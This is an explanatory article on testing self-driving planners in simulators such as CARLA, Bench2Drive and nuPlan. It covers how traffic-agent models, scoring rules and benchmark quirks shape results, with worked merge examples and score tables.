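# Urban Traffic Simulators as Testbeds for Self-Driving Decisions, and How the Behaviour of Simulated Road Users Changes the Results

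## How a driving system is tested in a simulated city

A traffic simulator for self-driving cars is a program that models a stretch of road, the people and vehicles on it, and the motion of the car under test, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Developers connect their driving software to the simulator instead of a real car and record what the software does. The part of the software that decides where the car goes next is the planner, or driving policy. Every other simulated road user, from a cyclist to an ambulance, is a traffic agent. The choice of how traffic agents move can determine whether the ego vehicle passes a test or crashes.

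### Why developers simulate

The usual argument for simulation starts with how rarely people die on the road per mile driven. In 2013 the United States recorded 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel without a single death to show, at 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal crash, the probability of n such miles in a row is R^n. The fleet has made its case once a car exactly as deadly as a human-driven one would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

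n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

With R = 0.9999999891, the required distance is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. This is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If the fleet's death rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

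The safer human drivers are, the more miles a driving system needs to show that it is as safe as they are. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from the US road-safety agency, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of the year. At that rate, the same formula gives about 294 million miles.

Waymo has now come close to the RAND figure. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities. Those miles are good evidence on injuries, which are far more common than deaths. By the company's own count, its cars had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or worse per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But this evidence is only available after the cars are on the road. Waymo describes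 the figures as retrospective validation and uses separate methods to judge whether its system is ready, which it sets out in a document called a safety case.

Driving software also keeps changing, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that a change can require new evidence. It also notes that road testing exposes other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find. A simulator can repeat a hazardous event exactly, cheaply and on many computers at once. It can also supply events that would be impractical or dangerous to capture on a real road (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles*). A developer worried about a child running out from behind a parked van can simulate that scene overnight with the van in a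 thousand positions, then repeat the tests after the next software update.

### One step of the simulation

A simulated drive consists of many short steps. In nuPlan, a benchmark built on about 1,300 hours of recorded city driving, each test lasts 15 seconds and is divided into 150 steps of a tenth of a second. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens in each step. The planner receives the current scene and returns a trajectory, which is a list of positions the ego vehicle should pass through over the next few seconds. A low-level controller uses the trajectory to move the ego vehicle forward by one step, and a traffic model moves all the other road users by the same step. The new positions become the planner's next input.

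The planner proposes several seconds of driving, but the simulator uses only the first 0.1 seconds before requesting a new proposal. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle covers one metre in that time. The planner therefore has many chances to correct a bad choice, provided that the surrounding traffic leaves room.

Tests differ in how much of the car is simulated. Often the driving software runs on ordinary computers and everything else is virtual. Developers can also connect the car's real onboard computer to the simulator, or drive a real vehicle in partly virtual surroundings.

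Simulators also differ in how they present the scene to the driving software. Sensor-level simulators, such as the open-source CARLA, draw the scene as the car's camera, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) or radar would record it. They can test the whole chain, including whether the software notices a pedestrian at all, but they need a lot of computation. End-to-end systems, which go straight from sensor data to a path or to driving commands, generally have to be tested this way. Object-level simulators, such as nuPlan, give the planner a table of positions, speeds and sizes. They run fast enough for thousands of tests, but they cannot show whether the car would have recognised what was in front of it. Many sensor-level simulators contain an object-level one that moves everything before the scene is drawn, and poorly simulated traffic can distort the results of either kind.

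### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test leaves out the cycle. The tester gives the planner a moment from a recorded drive, compares the path it proposes with the path the human driver took, and moves on to the next recorded moment. A common measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the two paths. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the planner's decisions, so each one affects what the planner receives afterwards.

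Suppose a planner steers 2 cm too far to the left at every step. An open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path each time, so the error never grows. A closed-loop test lets the error accumulate, and after 150 steps the car is 3 m off course, most of the width of a lane. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop measures often penalise sound alternatives. A planner that waits behind a stopped bus scores lower if the recorded driver overtook it.

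Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners very differently. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published open-loop displacement errors and closed-loop Driving Scores for seven planners. The Driving Score is CARLA's grade for completing a route without infractions. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst Driving Score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92 m, and the best score, 65.89. If a small error reliably meant good driving, the rank correlation between error and score would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but the seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither value differs reliably from zero. They also describe an earlier result by Li and colleagues that is perhaps stronger evidence against open-loop testing. A small neural network given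 only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or other road users, matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset.

Open-loop tests are still used because they are quick and give nearly the same result every time, while a closed-loop run in CARLA can take hours per planner and varies from one run to the next. The first version of the NAVSIM benchmark falls between the two. The planner plans once, and the simulator carries out that plan for a few seconds while the surrounding traffic does not react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based scoring, which seems right, since the planner never has to respond to the results of its plan.

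### How the other road users move

A closed loop guarantees that the ego vehicle's actions carry over from one step to the next, but not that other road users respond to them. Testers generally use recordings, hand-written rules or trained models to move those road users.

Under log replay, every traffic agent repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. The traffic is realistic as long as the ego vehicle stays close to what the recorded driver did. Once it departs from the recording, the other cars still move in response to the recorded driver. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained among reactive agents but tested against replayed ones, on the grounds that reactive agents in the test would mix errors in the traffic model with errors in the ego vehicle's own predictions. This is a fair reason to use replay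 for a reproducible comparison of prediction models, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn how a car copes in traffic, since a driver who merges or edges into a junction relies on other road users to respond.

Rule-based traffic responds to the car being tested, within limits. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car ahead, and a rule called MOBIL decides when to change lanes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move their background vehicles by simple rules of this kind or by replay. Rules need little computing power, and a tester can trace why a simulated car braked. They reproduce the broad patterns of traffic reasonably well but miss much of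 the variation between drivers. They can also leave out whole kinds of response. For example, nuPlan's standard reactive cars follow the vehicle ahead in their own lane but do not react to one moving in from the next lane.

Learned agents get their behaviour from recordings of real drivers. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, takes N recorded examples, each pairing a situation s with the action a that the driver took in it. Training then adjusts a model π to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

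L = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(s), a)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's action is from the driver's. In the simulator, the model runs repeatedly, each time on a scene that its earlier outputs helped produce. Such agents can respond to cars in neighbouring lanes, and they can pull over or turn without hand-written rules. Open-loop training also leaves them with a weakness, because small errors can lead them into situations unlike any in the recordings, where the model has had few relevant examples to learn from. Odd behaviour by the ego vehicle can do the same, which is a problem because such behaviour is one of the things a test should catch.

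### A worked example: merging ahead of a faster car

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. If the ego vehicle moves into a lane 20 m ahead of a car doing 15 m/s and then holds 10 m/s, the gap closes at 5 m/s, so the TTC is 20 / 5 = 4 s.

If the recorded driver behind had an empty lane ahead and never slowed down, that car continues at 15 m/s under log replay, and the two cars collide after 4 s.

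If the rear driver reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks from 20 m to 15 m before braking begins. Braking takes 2.5 s to remove the 5 m/s difference in speed, and the gap shrinks by another 5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 m, to a minimum of 8.75 m. If the driver reacts after 2.5 s instead, the gap is 7.5 m when braking begins and shrinks by the same 6.25 m, to a minimum of 1.25 m.

| Car behind | Smallest gap | Smallest TTC | Result |
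|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay, never brakes | 0 m, after 4 s | 0 s | Crash |
| Brakes after 1 s | 8.75 m, after 3.5 s | 3.0 s | Pass |
| Brakes after 2.5 s | 1.25 m, after 5 s | 1.1 s | Near miss |

The planner made the same decision in every row. With braking at 2 m/s², the cars collide if the driver takes longer than 2.75 s to react. At 1.5 m/s², even the driver who reacts after 2.5 s hits the ego vehicle. The reaction time and braking strength chosen for the simulated driver therefore determine much of the result before the planner runs. Even the crash under log replay may not count against the planner, because some benchmarks penalise only collisions that they consider the ego vehicle's fault, and here the other car hits it from behind.

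Replay can also make a test too easy. Suppose the human driver in the recording merged, and the driver behind slowed to let the car in. The replayed car behind will slow at the same moment in every test, even if the planner merges later, more abruptly or with less room than the human did.

Rule-based traffic also responds unrealistically to the merge. A car that follows only the vehicle ahead in its own lane doesn't react as the ego vehicle drifts across, then brakes when the slow vehicle is suddenly in front of it, often harder than a person would. A human driver might have lifted off the accelerator on seeing the indicator, or sped up to close the gap. A learned agent could do either, depending on what drivers in its training data did.

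### False confidence and false alarms

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can mislead. If the simulator is easier than reality, it misses failures that would occur on the road and gives the developer false confidence. If it is harder than reality or behaves less sensibly, it produces false alarms, which are failures that would not happen on the road, and engineers spend their time on quirks of the simulator.

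The merge result could be a false alarm or false confidence, depending on how quickly real drivers react. If nearly everyone on that road reacts within a second, the crash under log replay is a false alarm, and a team that takes it seriously may end up with a car that will not merge in busy traffic. If some real drivers are looking at their phones and take three seconds, a simulator in which everybody reacts after one second gives false confidence. The reaction times have to come from observing real drivers, not from the simulator.

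The same traffic model can make a planner look safer or less safe than it is. Hagedorn and colleagues found that the rule-based cars in nuPlan leave large gaps and yield early, which makes many planners look safer than they are. But when the planner uses the same car-following rules as the traffic, neither accounts for vehicles in the next lane, which causes collisions and sudden braking that more attentive traffic could have avoided. These errors do not necessarily cancel out when results are averaged. Timid traffic helps an aggressive planner more than a cautious one, so it can change the planners' ranking as well as their scores.

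Rendered images can also cause false alarms. In a sensor-level experiment on recorded Waymo scenes, *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner, the routes, the starting positions and the other vehicle's movements the same, and changed only the method for rendering that vehicle. The vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction, or stood still facing the ego vehicle. Closed-loop outcomes differed between rendering methods. A flaw in one image can change a steering decision, which changes the ego vehicle's position and therefore the next image. If the ego vehicle eventually crashes, it is hard to tell whether the planner or the renderer caused the crash.

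## CARLA and Bench2Drive: an artificial city with scripted events

Most academic researchers who run closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving systems use CARLA, an open-source simulator. Artists designed its fictional towns, hand-written rules control the ordinary traffic, and short scripts create the dangerous situations. Testers can inspect and change the behaviour of every other road user, but a planner trained in CARLA can score well by learning patterns specific to its artificial city.

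### The city and its background traffic

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built CARLA on Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine. Racing simulators had no pedestrians or junctions, and commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V gave researchers too little control. A server program runs the simulated world and draws it. The driving software connects to the server, receives sensor readings and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. Testers use the same connection to set the weather and the number of cars and pedestrians.

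CARLA's first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. Its only ordinary sensor was a colour camera, but it could also supply the exact depth and correct label of every pixel, so researchers could test a planner without perception errors. Later versions added lidar, radar and much larger maps, including Town 13, which covers 100 km². The first CARLA tests were much less strict than later ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination in time, even if it ignored speed limits and traffic lights.

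The first background cars kept to their lanes, obeyed lights and speed limits, chose a direction at junctions and tried to avoid other road users. Pedestrians wandered along a map that favoured pavements and crossings. In later versions, a module called the Traffic Manager drives the background cars. It gives each car a path along its lane and usually picks turns at random at junctions. At every step it checks for obstacles on the path and for red lights, then sets the car's speed and steering. Testers can set the following distance, the speed relative to the limit and the share of cars that run red lights. A Traffic Manager car will brake for an ego vehicle in its path, but it does not predict what the ego vehicle will do, so it cannot make room for a merge before the merge begins.

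### A cut-in, step by step

A companion program, ScenarioRunner, runs the events. Each event has a location on the map, a set of vehicles or pedestrians, a condition that triggers it and a list of movements. In StaticCutIn, for example, a car leaves a lane of stopped traffic and pulls in front of the ego vehicle.

Before the ego vehicle arrives, the program places a row of stationary cars in the neighbouring lane and picks one of them to move. When the ego vehicle is within a set distance or a set number of seconds of the point where the two cars' paths will cross, the chosen car pulls out into the ego vehicle's lane and drives on. The ego vehicle has to slow down or stop to avoid it.

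The stationary cars never move, whatever the ego vehicle does. Traffic Manager cars behind the ego vehicle brake when it brakes. The timing of the cut-in depends on the ego vehicle, but the script has no step for yielding to an approaching car. A human driver who misjudged the gap might stop halfway out of the lane, whereas here the planner has to resolve the whole conflict.

The starting condition also affects how hard the event is. Suppose the car pulls out when the ego vehicle is 30 m away. A planner driving at 10 m/s has 3 s before it reaches the spot, and one driving at 5 m/s has 6 s. If the script instead starts 3 s before arrival, both have 3 s to react, but the slower car needs less distance to stop. Driving slowly makes the event easier in both cases.

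Some events involve even less interaction. In one event from ScenarioRunner's *List of Supported Scenarios*, a car drives ahead of the ego vehicle, slows down and stops. The event ends when the ego vehicle has stopped close enough behind it or the time runs out. Other events can trap a cautious planner. In ParkedObstacleTwoWays, an obstacle blocks the lane and the ego vehicle has to cross into the oncoming lane to get past. A planner that waits for a perfectly safe gap might wait forever, so CARLA's public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard, releases a trapped car after four minutes and deducts points.

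### The Driving Score

Entrants to the Leaderboard send their driving systems along set routes through CARLA's towns, where they meet many such events. A system may use up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, but it must not read the simulator's own record of where everything is. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the main grade, the Driving Score, as an average over n routes:

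DS = (1/n) × Σ (RC_i × Π p_j)

RC_i is the percentage of route i that the car completed, and each p_j is the penalty factor for one infraction on that route. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and running one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

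A crash lowers the score but does not end the route, and because penalties multiply, a car can sometimes score higher on a long route by stopping early. A car that runs one red light in each tenth of a route scores 100 × 0.7^10 = 2.8 if it finishes, but 30 × 0.7^3 = 10.3 if it stops after three tenths. Entrants noticed this and began ending their drives early. From March 2025, in version 2.1, the organisers of CARLA's leaderboard replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one and advised against comparing the new scores with older ones.

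*Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) addressed the same weakness by shortening the routes. On a long route, one mistake can sharply lower the score of a planner that otherwise drove well. A planner that covers 90% of the route scores 63 if it runs one red light and 44.1 if it runs two. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m, each built around a single event, with five routes for each of 44 kinds of event. A tester can see which events a planner fails, and a mistake on one route does not lower the scores on the others. Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction.

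### What slow driving costs

Under Leaderboard 2.0, the simulator compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby traffic at every quarter of the route and multiplies the score by a factor as low as 0.7 if the car is too slow. Four penalties of 0.7 would reduce the score for a completed, crash-free route to 24 points. Bench2Drive leaves this check out of the Driving Score. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the benchmark compares the car's speed with surrounding traffic at 20 points along each route and reports the result separately as Efficiency.

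The same planner can therefore have two quite different Driving Scores. Wang and colleagues give 65.89 for Hydra-NeXt with the slow-driving penalty and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which also relax the time limit. Published scores for other planners moved by very different amounts:

| Planner | With slow-driving penalty | Bench2Drive rules |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 |
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 |
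| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 |

Hydra-MDP leads DriveAdapter by ten points in the first column and trails it by four in the second. The order of UniAD and VAD also reverses. The two columns come from separate runs, so chance and software changes may account for part of the difference, but DriveAdapter's twenty-point gain is hard to explain that way.

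I would not call either rule wrong.

If a score has no speed penalty, a car that crawls through a city loses no points for getting in other drivers' way, and it has more time to react to scripted events. However, a planner should not lose points for slowing down for a real hazard. A Driving Score means little unless the scoring rules are reported with it.

### Scores near 90

Scores under Bench2Drive's rules have roughly doubled, from 45.81 for UniAD, an influential end-to-end system from 2023, to 89.15 for SparseDriveV2. Bench2Drive's public ranking runs from 18.05 for AD-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without looking at the road, to 89.07 for AlignDrive. The July 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists two newer systems, MAPLE at 88.30 and TakeVLA at 89.72. Planners that do well on Bench2Drive also tend to do well on the NAVSIM benchmark.

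TakeVLA averages 89.72 points but finishes only 73.73% of the routes without an infraction. Each of those routes earns 100 points, so the rest must average about 61, roughly what a car gets for finishing a route after hitting one vehicle. UniAD succeeds on 16.36% of routes, and the same calculation gives an average of about 35 for the rest, close to the score for finishing after two vehicle collisions. A car can therefore score near 90 while making a serious mistake on one short drive in four.

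The score differences between the top systems are also very small. One vehicle collision on an otherwise perfect route lowers that route's score by 40 points and the average over 220 routes by 0.18. SparseDriveV2 leads AlignDrive by 0.08, less than the effect of half a collision, and TakeVLA's lead over SparseDriveV2 equals the effect of about three collisions. Results in CARLA vary from run to run, so single runs are not enough to rank these systems.

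### How much of the driving the planner does

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, tested a car that ignores its sensors. It drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. On Dev10, a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive that developers often use, this blind car scored 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. It succeeded on two of the ten routes, so the other eight averaged about 36, the score for a finished route with two vehicle collisions. With only ten routes, one collision can change the average by up to four points, and UniAD's lead over the blind car is 4.85 points.

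They also found that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which converts the planner's proposed path into steering, sometimes overrides that path. The controller calculates one angle towards the path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the target-point angle if that angle is smaller or the car is tracking badly. This was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios it replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames. The override can correct a planner's drift, but it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

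With the substitution turned off, UniAD's score on Dev10 fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate fell to zero. VAD's score hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A drop of nearly 34 points is too large to come from bad luck on one or two routes. The controller had been doing much of UniAD's driving and almost none of VAD's, so the original scores were not a fair comparison of the two planners.

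The route signal caused another problem. In the training data, the target point is usually about 5 m ahead of the car and moves smoothly, but in the test it is roughly ten times as far away and jumps forward by tens of metres. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues matched the test to the training data, with the steering substitution still off, VAD rose to 59.32 and UniAD to 26.06. Some apparent bad driving in a benchmark can therefore come from a mismatch between training and test inputs.

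Bench2Drive's comfort grade had a simpler fault. It divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts the smooth ones, including those in which the car is stopped. Across eight models, the grade correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues graded comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Familiar events in unfamiliar forms

Developers usually train CARLA planners on the same kinds of events that the benchmark contains. A scripted car does much the same thing every time, so a planner can learn the script. *Driving on Memory* (2026) gives an example.

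The model in that work, Memory-DrivoR, drives from memory. In the simpler versions of HighwayCutIn, where a car joins the motorway in front of the ego vehicle, it learned to slow down at the merge. It could not have used its starting speed as a cue, because every route begins with the ego vehicle at a standstill. This habit would not help at a real motorway merge, where the other car would not be there every time.

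Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, measured the problem by changing the events. They built 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA event and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. They ran seven learned planners three times each and averaged the results. On average, the success rate was 22.8% lower with the altered events than with the standard ones.

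| Planner | Success, standard event | Success, altered event |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The rule-based expert reads the positions of all objects directly from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new events. Its results show that a car can complete nearly all the altered routes. PlanT 2.0 also receives exact positions, yet its performance fell more than any other planner's, so perception errors cannot fully explain the planners' lower performance.

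Small changes to a scene showed which cues the planners had learned to rely on. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from roadworks but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was removed instead. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, planners often drove into them, because CARLA's standard events nearly always leave a way past. All four of the stronger planners hit a wall that stretched across the road, usually one with a picture of a road printed on it. TransFuser++ did so even though it has lidar.

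A printed wall is not a common hazard, and these results are not a forecast of crashes. The result on the blocked road is more worrying, because any driver would know to stop. The planners did better when they only had to slow for something unfamiliar ahead. Their combined score fell by an average of 7.2% in those cases, so they had learned more than a list of objects.

Even the unaltered events in Town 13 were harder for some systems than Bench2Drive. Orion's score fell from 77.8 to 53.0 and HiP-AD's from 86.8 to 74.1, while TransFuser++'s barely changed, at 83.3. The routes differ in several ways, so this comparison is less controlled than the paired one, but it suggests that some planners had also adapted to particular places.

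### Changing the traffic

Another way to make a script harder to learn is to search for versions that cause crashes. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) does this for eight situations that the US road-safety agency identifies as common before crashes, such as an unprotected left turn. It uses four methods to produce 2,352 test scenarios in CARLA. One method adjusts a cyclist's starting position until the ego vehicle hits the cyclist. Another takes an existing path for a nearby car, changes it slightly, runs the test and uses the result to choose the next change. The other two search within traffic rules or physical limits, because an unrestricted search can produce movements that no real road user would make.

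In these tests the traffic adapts to the planner between runs, but during a run each car follows the path set by the search. Xu and colleagues tested four driving systems trained by trial and error and found a trade-off between performance in ordinary traffic and in the dangerous scenarios. Some scenarios caused trouble for several systems, which makes them more useful than scenarios that work on only one. The crash rate from such a test does not measure how often a car would crash on the road, because the search selects for crashes.

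*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scripts with real traffic. Yu and colleagues took 800 scenes from 100 hours of roadside video at 15 Beijing junctions, rebuilt the junctions in CARLA and replayed the recorded road users. The ego vehicle takes the place of one recorded car. They chose replay because making every road user in a crowded junction reactive would be slow, and because they judged existing reactive models too unstable in dense traffic. The replayed traffic is more varied and lifelike than scripted traffic, but it has the weakness of log replay shown in the merging example.

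RIFT is a method for training background cars in CARLA, intended to make traffic both lifelike and responsive. It first trains a model to imitate recorded drivers, then improves it inside the simulator. The model controls the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. For each of these cars, it generates many possible paths, the program simulates them, and training favours the paths that turn out better than the others.

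*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in that forward step. RIFT keeps each proposed path fixed after the first moment, and the surrounding cars do not respond to it. A merge that works only if the car behind slows down would look like a collision, so training could steer the background cars away from a manoeuvre that human drivers perform routinely. At every step, ForSim has the car plan again, keeping to the new path closest to its original intention, and predicts again how everyone else will move.

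Chen and colleagues report that this made the background cars consistently safer without a loss of efficiency, realism or comfort. That is a clear improvement for training a traffic model, but when testing a planner, safer traffic may hide the planner's mistakes, as nuPlan's early-yielding cars do. The scripted cut-in car in Bench2Drive is crude, but it does not hide mistakes in this way.

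## nuPlan: recorded city traffic with rule-based drivers

nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, starts each test at a recorded moment in real city traffic, whereas CARLA's towns and events are invented. A planner then takes over from the human driver, while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow a formula with six adjustable numbers.

### The recordings

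*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Human drivers in 31 identically equipped cars followed known routes, for example between hotels and casinos on the Las Vegas Strip. The data include double parking in Boston, a local custom in Pittsburgh about who goes first in left turns, and driving on the left in Singapore. The data exclude night and heavy rain, which would have made the automatic labelling less accurate, so a nuPlan score doesn't show how a planner would drive in those conditions.

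Software labelled the other road users after the drives, so it could use later sightings of a car to correct earlier ones, which a self-driving car cannot do while driving. It also inferred the colour of traffic lights from the traffic, marking a light green if cars moved through the junction and red if they stopped in front of it. In a check of about 1,000 frames, this method was right 68.7% of the time, so a planner in nuPlan sometimes has to obey a light that was really a different colour.

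Karnchanachari and colleagues sorted the scenes into 73 types and used 14 of them, such as changing lane or waiting for a pedestrian, to score entries in a public competition in 2023. Most later work uses Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of those 14 types. Karnchanachari's team also trained a network, UrbanDriver, only on Las Vegas and tested it in closed loop among reactive cars. Its score fell from 0.57 out of 1 in Las Vegas to 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore.

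### Three tests on the same scenes

In nuPlan's open-loop test, the planner repeatedly proposes a path for the next eight seconds, and the score depends on how far these paths are from the human driver's, in position and heading. A proposed path counts as a miss if it strays more than 6 m within three seconds, 8 m within five or 16 m within eight. If more than 30% of the proposed paths miss, the scenario scores zero.

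The two closed-loop tests differ only in how the other vehicles move. In the non-reactive test they follow the recording, while in the reactive test the car-following formula IDM moves them, starting from their recorded positions and speeds. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements in both tests.

### How nuPlan grades a drive

Both closed-loop tests use the same score, which runs from 0 to 100. The supplement to the best-known study of the benchmark, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, gives the formula for one scenario:

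score = 100 × (product of the multipliers) × (Σ weight × sub-score) / (Σ weight)

| Part | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | Multiplier | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; 0.5 for hitting one object, such as a cone |
| Drivable area | Multiplier | 0 for leaving the road |
| Driving direction | Multiplier | 0.5 after more than 2 m in oncoming traffic, 0 after more than 6 m |
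| Making progress | Multiplier | 0 for covering less than 20% of the human's distance |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 | 1 if it always stays above 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Share of the human's distance, at most 1 |
| Speed limit | Weight 4 | Falls with the size and length of the violation |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

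A car that does everything right but covers only 80% of the human's distance scores 100 × (5 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 93.75. One moment with a time to collision below 0.95 s lowers the score by 31 points, and one hard jolt lowers it by 12.5. A car that hits another car loses all 100 points, which lowers the average over Val14 by 0.09.

A collision is the planner's fault if the ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or touches one with its side while the ego vehicle is between lanes or in a junction. The planner is not penalised if another car hits the ego vehicle from behind or while it is standing still. This makes sense under log replay, because a replayed car cannot brake to avoid the ego vehicle.

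The pass/fail parts of the score can hide changes in driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a planner called Plan-R1 on Val14 scenarios. One was trained only to imitate people, and the other was also trained in simulation with a reward close to the nuPlan score. The simulation training raised the score by 3.4 points against replayed traffic and 6.7 against IDM cars. In both cases it also slightly increased the average worst jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The comfort term did not change reliably against replayed traffic and fell by less than one point in a hundred against IDM cars. Road keeping and progress improved, but the ride did not become smoother.

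### The formula that drives the other cars

An IDM car follows the centre line of its lane. At every step, the program finds the nearest object that overlaps the car's path and calculates an acceleration:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, usually the speed limit, and Δv is how much faster the car is going than the object ahead. The gap to that object is s, the gap the driver wants is s\*, and the smallest acceptable gap is s₀. T is the headway, the time in seconds that the driver wants to keep behind the car in front. The maximum acceleration is a, comfortable braking is b, and δ, normally 4, is how sharply the car stops accelerating as it nears v₀.

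The term with v₀ limits the car to its desired speed, and the term with s\* slows it when the gap s is too small. On an empty road, s is so large that the second term is close to zero. A car approaching a stationary queue stops with a gap of s₀.

Karnchanachari and colleagues explain that the program looks only along the car's own path because a search for the nearest object in any direction often finds a car in the next lane. As a partial remedy for merges, they stretch every car's outline forwards in proportion to its speed, so the outline of a car joining at an angle enters the other car's path a little sooner. This gives little extra warning in an ordinary lane change, because the car points almost straight along the road.

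### The merge under IDM

In the merge described earlier, the ego vehicle moves in 20 m ahead of a car doing 15 m/s and then holds 10 m/s. Suppose the rear car has a desired speed of 15 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². Before the merge its lane is empty, and its acceleration is

1 × [1 − (15/15)⁴ − 0] = 0

The rear car therefore keeps its speed until the ego vehicle is in its lane. At that moment, the gap the rear driver wants is

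s\* = 2 + 15 × 1.5 + 15 × 5 / (2 × √2) = 2 + 22.5 + 26.5 = 51 m

and the acceleration becomes

1 × [1 − 1 − (51/20)²] = −6.5 m/s²

That is emergency braking, more than three times the comfortable rate in the formula's own settings. A crash was not close, since steady braking of 5² / (2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s² would have matched the two speeds just before contact. The formula gives ten times as much because the gap is 31 m smaller than the rear driver wants. With the settings that Dauner and colleagues list for IDM, a minimum gap of 1 m and comfortable braking of 3 m/s², the result is still 5.1 m/s².

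The car also reacts with no delay. Calculated in steps of a tenth of a second, its speed drops to about 11.5 m/s within one second, and the gap never falls below about 15.8 m. In the earlier example, the human driver who reacted after one second and braked at 2 m/s² let the gap shrink to 8.75 m. An IDM car therefore responds to the merge better than any person, although it is worse at anticipating it.

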